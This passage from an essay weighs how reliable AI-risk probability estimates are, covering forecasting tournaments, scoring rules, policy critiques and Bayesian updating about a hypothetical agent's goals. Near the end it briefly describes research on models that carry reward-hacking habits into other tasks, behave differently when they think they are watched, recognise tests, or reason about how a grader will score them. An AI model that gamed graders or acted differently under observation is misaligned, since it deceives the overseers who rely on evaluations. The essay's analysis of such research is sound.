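The minority did better, but those who said no had no reason to lie. One of them expected 20% of the group to say yes. If she had been right, "no" would have scored +0.06 in the first term and "yes" −0.14. Honesty scores better because people reasonably treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the answer is no therefore expects the group to underestimate how many people agree with her. The proof assumes a large group whose members started with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, so it applies only loosely to a panel of ten.

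The figures in the table would be the same whether or not reinforcement turned out to be Agent-3's main goal, because the formula rewards people for reporting what they believe, and ten people can honestly believe something false.

In 2017, Prelec and two colleagues went further and proposed treating the surprisingly common answer as the group's best guess. For example, many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg expect most people to get this wrong, so Harrisburg is a more common answer than the group predicted. The method works when some members of the group know the truth. On AI goals, the surprisingly common answer might only be the one whose supporters feel most outnumbered.

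### How the tournament's short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists in each subject were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

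Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

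If the four surprises were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the specialists' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. They probably weren't independent, because language models that do better than expected on one test tend to do so on the others. If they amounted to a single surprise, the ratio would be only between two and four.

The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. If specialists generally expect rapid technological progress, that would explain why they were closer on AI and further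 off on climate.

Participants did far better than educated members of the public, but individually they failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat extending the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. Neither rule can be applied to a question about the goals of an AI that doesn't exist.

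Short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried about 2100 than the least accurate quarter. With only 38 questions, the test could have missed a modest relationship, but for now the results give no reason to prefer either group's estimate of the probability of extinction by AI. More questions will resolve in 2030. Older forecasts are unlikely to supply the missing evidence. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that most past exercises gave forecasters weak or unclear incentives and provided no simple baseline for comparison.

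### The case against using these numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction by AI. They republished the essay in October 2026, saying that the newer estimates were no more rigorous. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP panel.

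They argue that a democracy shouldn't limit its citizens' freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Restricting the release of open AI models would limit what some people and companies can do, so whoever supplies a probability to support the restriction must be able to justify that probability.

One way to justify an estimate is with a record of similar cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from other drivers' accidents, and choosing a different data set might change the answer by 20%. For extinction by AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. None of these shows how likely people are to build a superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

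A tested model could also justify a probability. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. The risk from AI depends on how the technology progresses and how people govern it, and no comparable model exists for either.

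That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". After months of debate in the tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists still put the probability of extinction by AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower. The forecasters' written reasons contained speculation that anyone could have produced. A good record on other subjects doesn't make such estimates much more credible. We wouldn't believe an excellent election forecaster who announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year.

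Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary scores can't show who exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably which forecaster is better.

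This overstates the difficulty, because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, about 80,000 questions are enough, or about 800 if every event has a true probability below 1%. On those rare events, the better forecaster gains about 0.00007 on average when the event doesn't happen and loses about 0.007 when it does, so she stays ahead unless at least 1% of the events happen. The true probabilities average 0.5%, so we would expect four of the 800 events to happen, and the chance of eight or more is only about 5%. So exaggeration can be detected in principle, but nobody has 800 resolved questions that resemble extinction by AI.

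The essay also suggests that the estimates are probably too high. It attributes this partly to worried people being more likely to enter the field and partly to the logarithmic score, which imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that happens. An unsure forecaster therefore has a reason to report the upper end of her range. But the essay concedes in a footnote that her expected score is best when she reports the mean of the probabilities she considers possible. When a few of those are much higher than the rest, the mean will exceed the median, but it is still the right number for an expected-value calculation.

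The paper concludes that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that help across a range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible.

### Expert judgement in safety engineering

Similar doubts apply to risks that are much better understood. Rae and Alexander studied how engineers use expert estimates of major accidents. They identified three reasons why an expert might predict better than other people: information that others lack, an understanding of causes, and general forecasting skill.

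Extra information seems to help surprisingly little. Insurance underwriters were only slightly better than lay people at judging mortality risks, although they regularly worked with the data that researchers tested them on. Experience doesn't build expertise unless people learn how their predictions turned out. For some safety-critical systems, the target failure rate is so low that no amount of operating data will confirm it, so the people who estimate it never learn whether they were right.

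Understanding of causes is a more promising reason to give experts extra weight. Rae and Alexander find this plausible when a mechanism is local and well understood. For Agent-3's goals, there is neither such a mechanism nor relevant past cases, and Rae and Alexander consider every form of expertise weakest under those conditions.

They recommend simple averages, and found no evidence that complicated ways of processing expert opinions produce better forecasts. They worry more that elaborate procedures make an estimate look more valid without making it more accurate. A month of workshops could do this to a 20% credence about Agent-3. As one remedy, they consider having experts describe the sources of risk, the existing protections and the quality of the evidence instead of measuring the risk. A panel can provide both this description and a number.

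### Which objections survive

Scott Alexander's defence of probabilities for one-off events, which includes his example of the three coins, refutes the view that such numbers are meaningless. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him about that. They object that these particular numbers are unreliable, and no argument about the meaning of probability can show that they are reliable.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities in policy alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions. One advantage of probabilities is that readers can track who predicts AI progress accurately. The essay it answers also supports forecasts of AI progress. However, the tournament's results suggest that a person's accuracy on AI progress reveals little about whether to trust their estimate of extinction.

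Those results also weaken some of the essay's advice. It says that anyone who trusts these estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI specialists', because past research found that forecasting experts do better. On the questions that have resolved so far, the superforecasters did no better overall and were less accurate on questions about AI.

In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked whether uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but this prediction also lacks a reference class and a record of skill. Englander would also like policies to do more good than harm if the risk turns out to be high, a test that the essay leaves out.

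A government that refuses to estimate a risk still takes a side when it decides whether to act. Suppose a restriction would cost $10 billion and halve the probability of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. Rejecting it as too expensive makes sense only if the probability without the restriction is below 2%. A government could instead reject the restriction on the principle that the state needs stronger evidence before it limits people's freedom. That position is coherent, and I think it is the strongest part of the essay's argument, but it is a claim about legitimate government and doesn't show that the risk is small.

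In a comment on the essay, another reader pointed out a problem for both sides. Policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, and they can't learn this from an overall probability of catastrophe. The chance that an asteroid will wipe us out may be low partly because we would try to deflect it, so a low probability is no reason to stop preparing. With AI, it is hard even to define a world without precautions, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them. Organisers should therefore ask for two probabilities, one with the policy and one without it, as in the COVID-19 study.

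### Matching the decision to the quality of the estimate

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which developers estimate their risks, independent experts audit the estimates, and regulators compare them with limits set in advance. Fixing the limit first stops people from moving it to suit the result. But an unvalidated estimate is a poor basis for a close decision. The $10 billion restriction has an expected benefit of $1.9 billion if the probability is 0.38%, and $15 billion if it is 3%. Those two probabilities are as far apart as the tournament's two medians for extinction by AI, so the decision would depend on which group the regulator believed.

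Suppose a rule requiring companies to report AI incidents costs $10 million and saves $15 million by exposing ordinary faults. The rule is worth having whatever the probability of catastrophe, so a regulator can adopt it without settling the dispute over that probability.

Sensitivity analysis shows which uncertain inputs matter to a decision. Suppose the two colleagues are considering spending $3 million on a stronger safeguard against reinforcement. They estimate a 20% chance that it will be needed, in which case the harm without it would be $20 million and the safeguard would prevent half of that. The expected benefit is 0.2 × $20 million × 0.5, or $2 million, which is less than the cost, so they shouldn't fund it. They then vary one input at a time.

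| Input | Low and high values | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is needed | 5% to 50% | $0.5 million to $5 million |
| Harm without it | $15 million to $25 million | $1.5 million to $2.5 million |
| Share of the harm prevented | 40% to 70% | $1.6 million to $2.8 million |

Only the probability can change the decision by itself, so the colleagues should investigate it first. They should also vary the estimates together. If the harm and the share prevented are both at their high values, the expected benefit is $3.5 million, even at a probability of 20%.

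They can now calculate the value of the experiment with the changed scoring rule. With their original figures for harm and effectiveness, the safeguard is worth funding above a probability of 30%. They think there is a 28% chance that the agent will switch. If it does, their credence rises to about 43%, and funding the safeguard has an expected gain of about $1.29 million after costs. If it doesn't, their credence falls to 11% and they leave the safeguard unfunded, as they would have done without the experiment. The expected value of the experiment is therefore 0.28 × $1.29 million, or about $360,000. Perfect knowledge of Agent-3's main goal would be worth 0.2 × $7 million, or $1.4 million, so they shouldn't spend more than that on any study of the question.

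### Revising the estimate when evidence arrives

The colleagues start with a credence of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. They think a switch is three times as likely if the claim is true (60%) as if it is false (20%), so a switch raises their odds to 3 to 4, a credence of about 43%.

The factor of three is a judgement, and people should write it down before they see the result, so that nobody who dislikes the result can decide afterwards that the experiment never meant much. The factor should also allow for the possibility that small agents are a poor guide to Agent-3. Suppose the colleagues think there is a 50% chance that the experiment is irrelevant. If it is, the probability of a switch is 30% whether or not the claim is true. The overall probability of a switch is then 45% if the claim is true (halfway between 60% and 30%) and 25% if it is false. The factor falls to 1.8, and their credence rises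 only to 31%. That is barely enough to justify funding the safeguard, so they might reasonably want a second experiment that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first.

Touzet and colleagues recommend updating risk models with new evaluations, incidents and results from red teams (people who deliberately try to make a system misbehave). Jackson and colleagues still list how to validate and update such models among the field's open problems. Much of the evidence on AI motivations in 2025 and 2026 has come from such sources, and people can easily read too much into it.

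Researchers have trained models with flawed rewards and then checked whether the bad habits spread to other tasks. These experiments are directly relevant to how training shapes goals, but the models are weaker than Agent-3, and the researchers often design the flaw to be easy to find. Other tests compare how a model behaves when it seems to think someone is watching with how it behaves when it doesn't. A difference suggests that the model is pursuing something other than the goals it displays. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the model may have recognised both situations as tests.

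Researchers also read models' written reasoning and examine their internal activity. A model that repeatedly reasons about how a grader will score it is more likely to be a reward-seeker than one that never mentions the grader. But training can change what a model writes without changing its goals, so a transcript that doesn't mention the grader should only slightly lower the probability that the model is a reward-seeker.

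Investigating real incidents has the advantage that nobody staged the behaviour. However, narrow habits can explain an agent's rule-breaking just as well as a desire for reward can. If both explanations make an incident equally likely, it shouldn't change the odds between them, however alarming it is. Incidents also come to light because something went wrong, so counting them can't show what share of AI systems have bad motivations.
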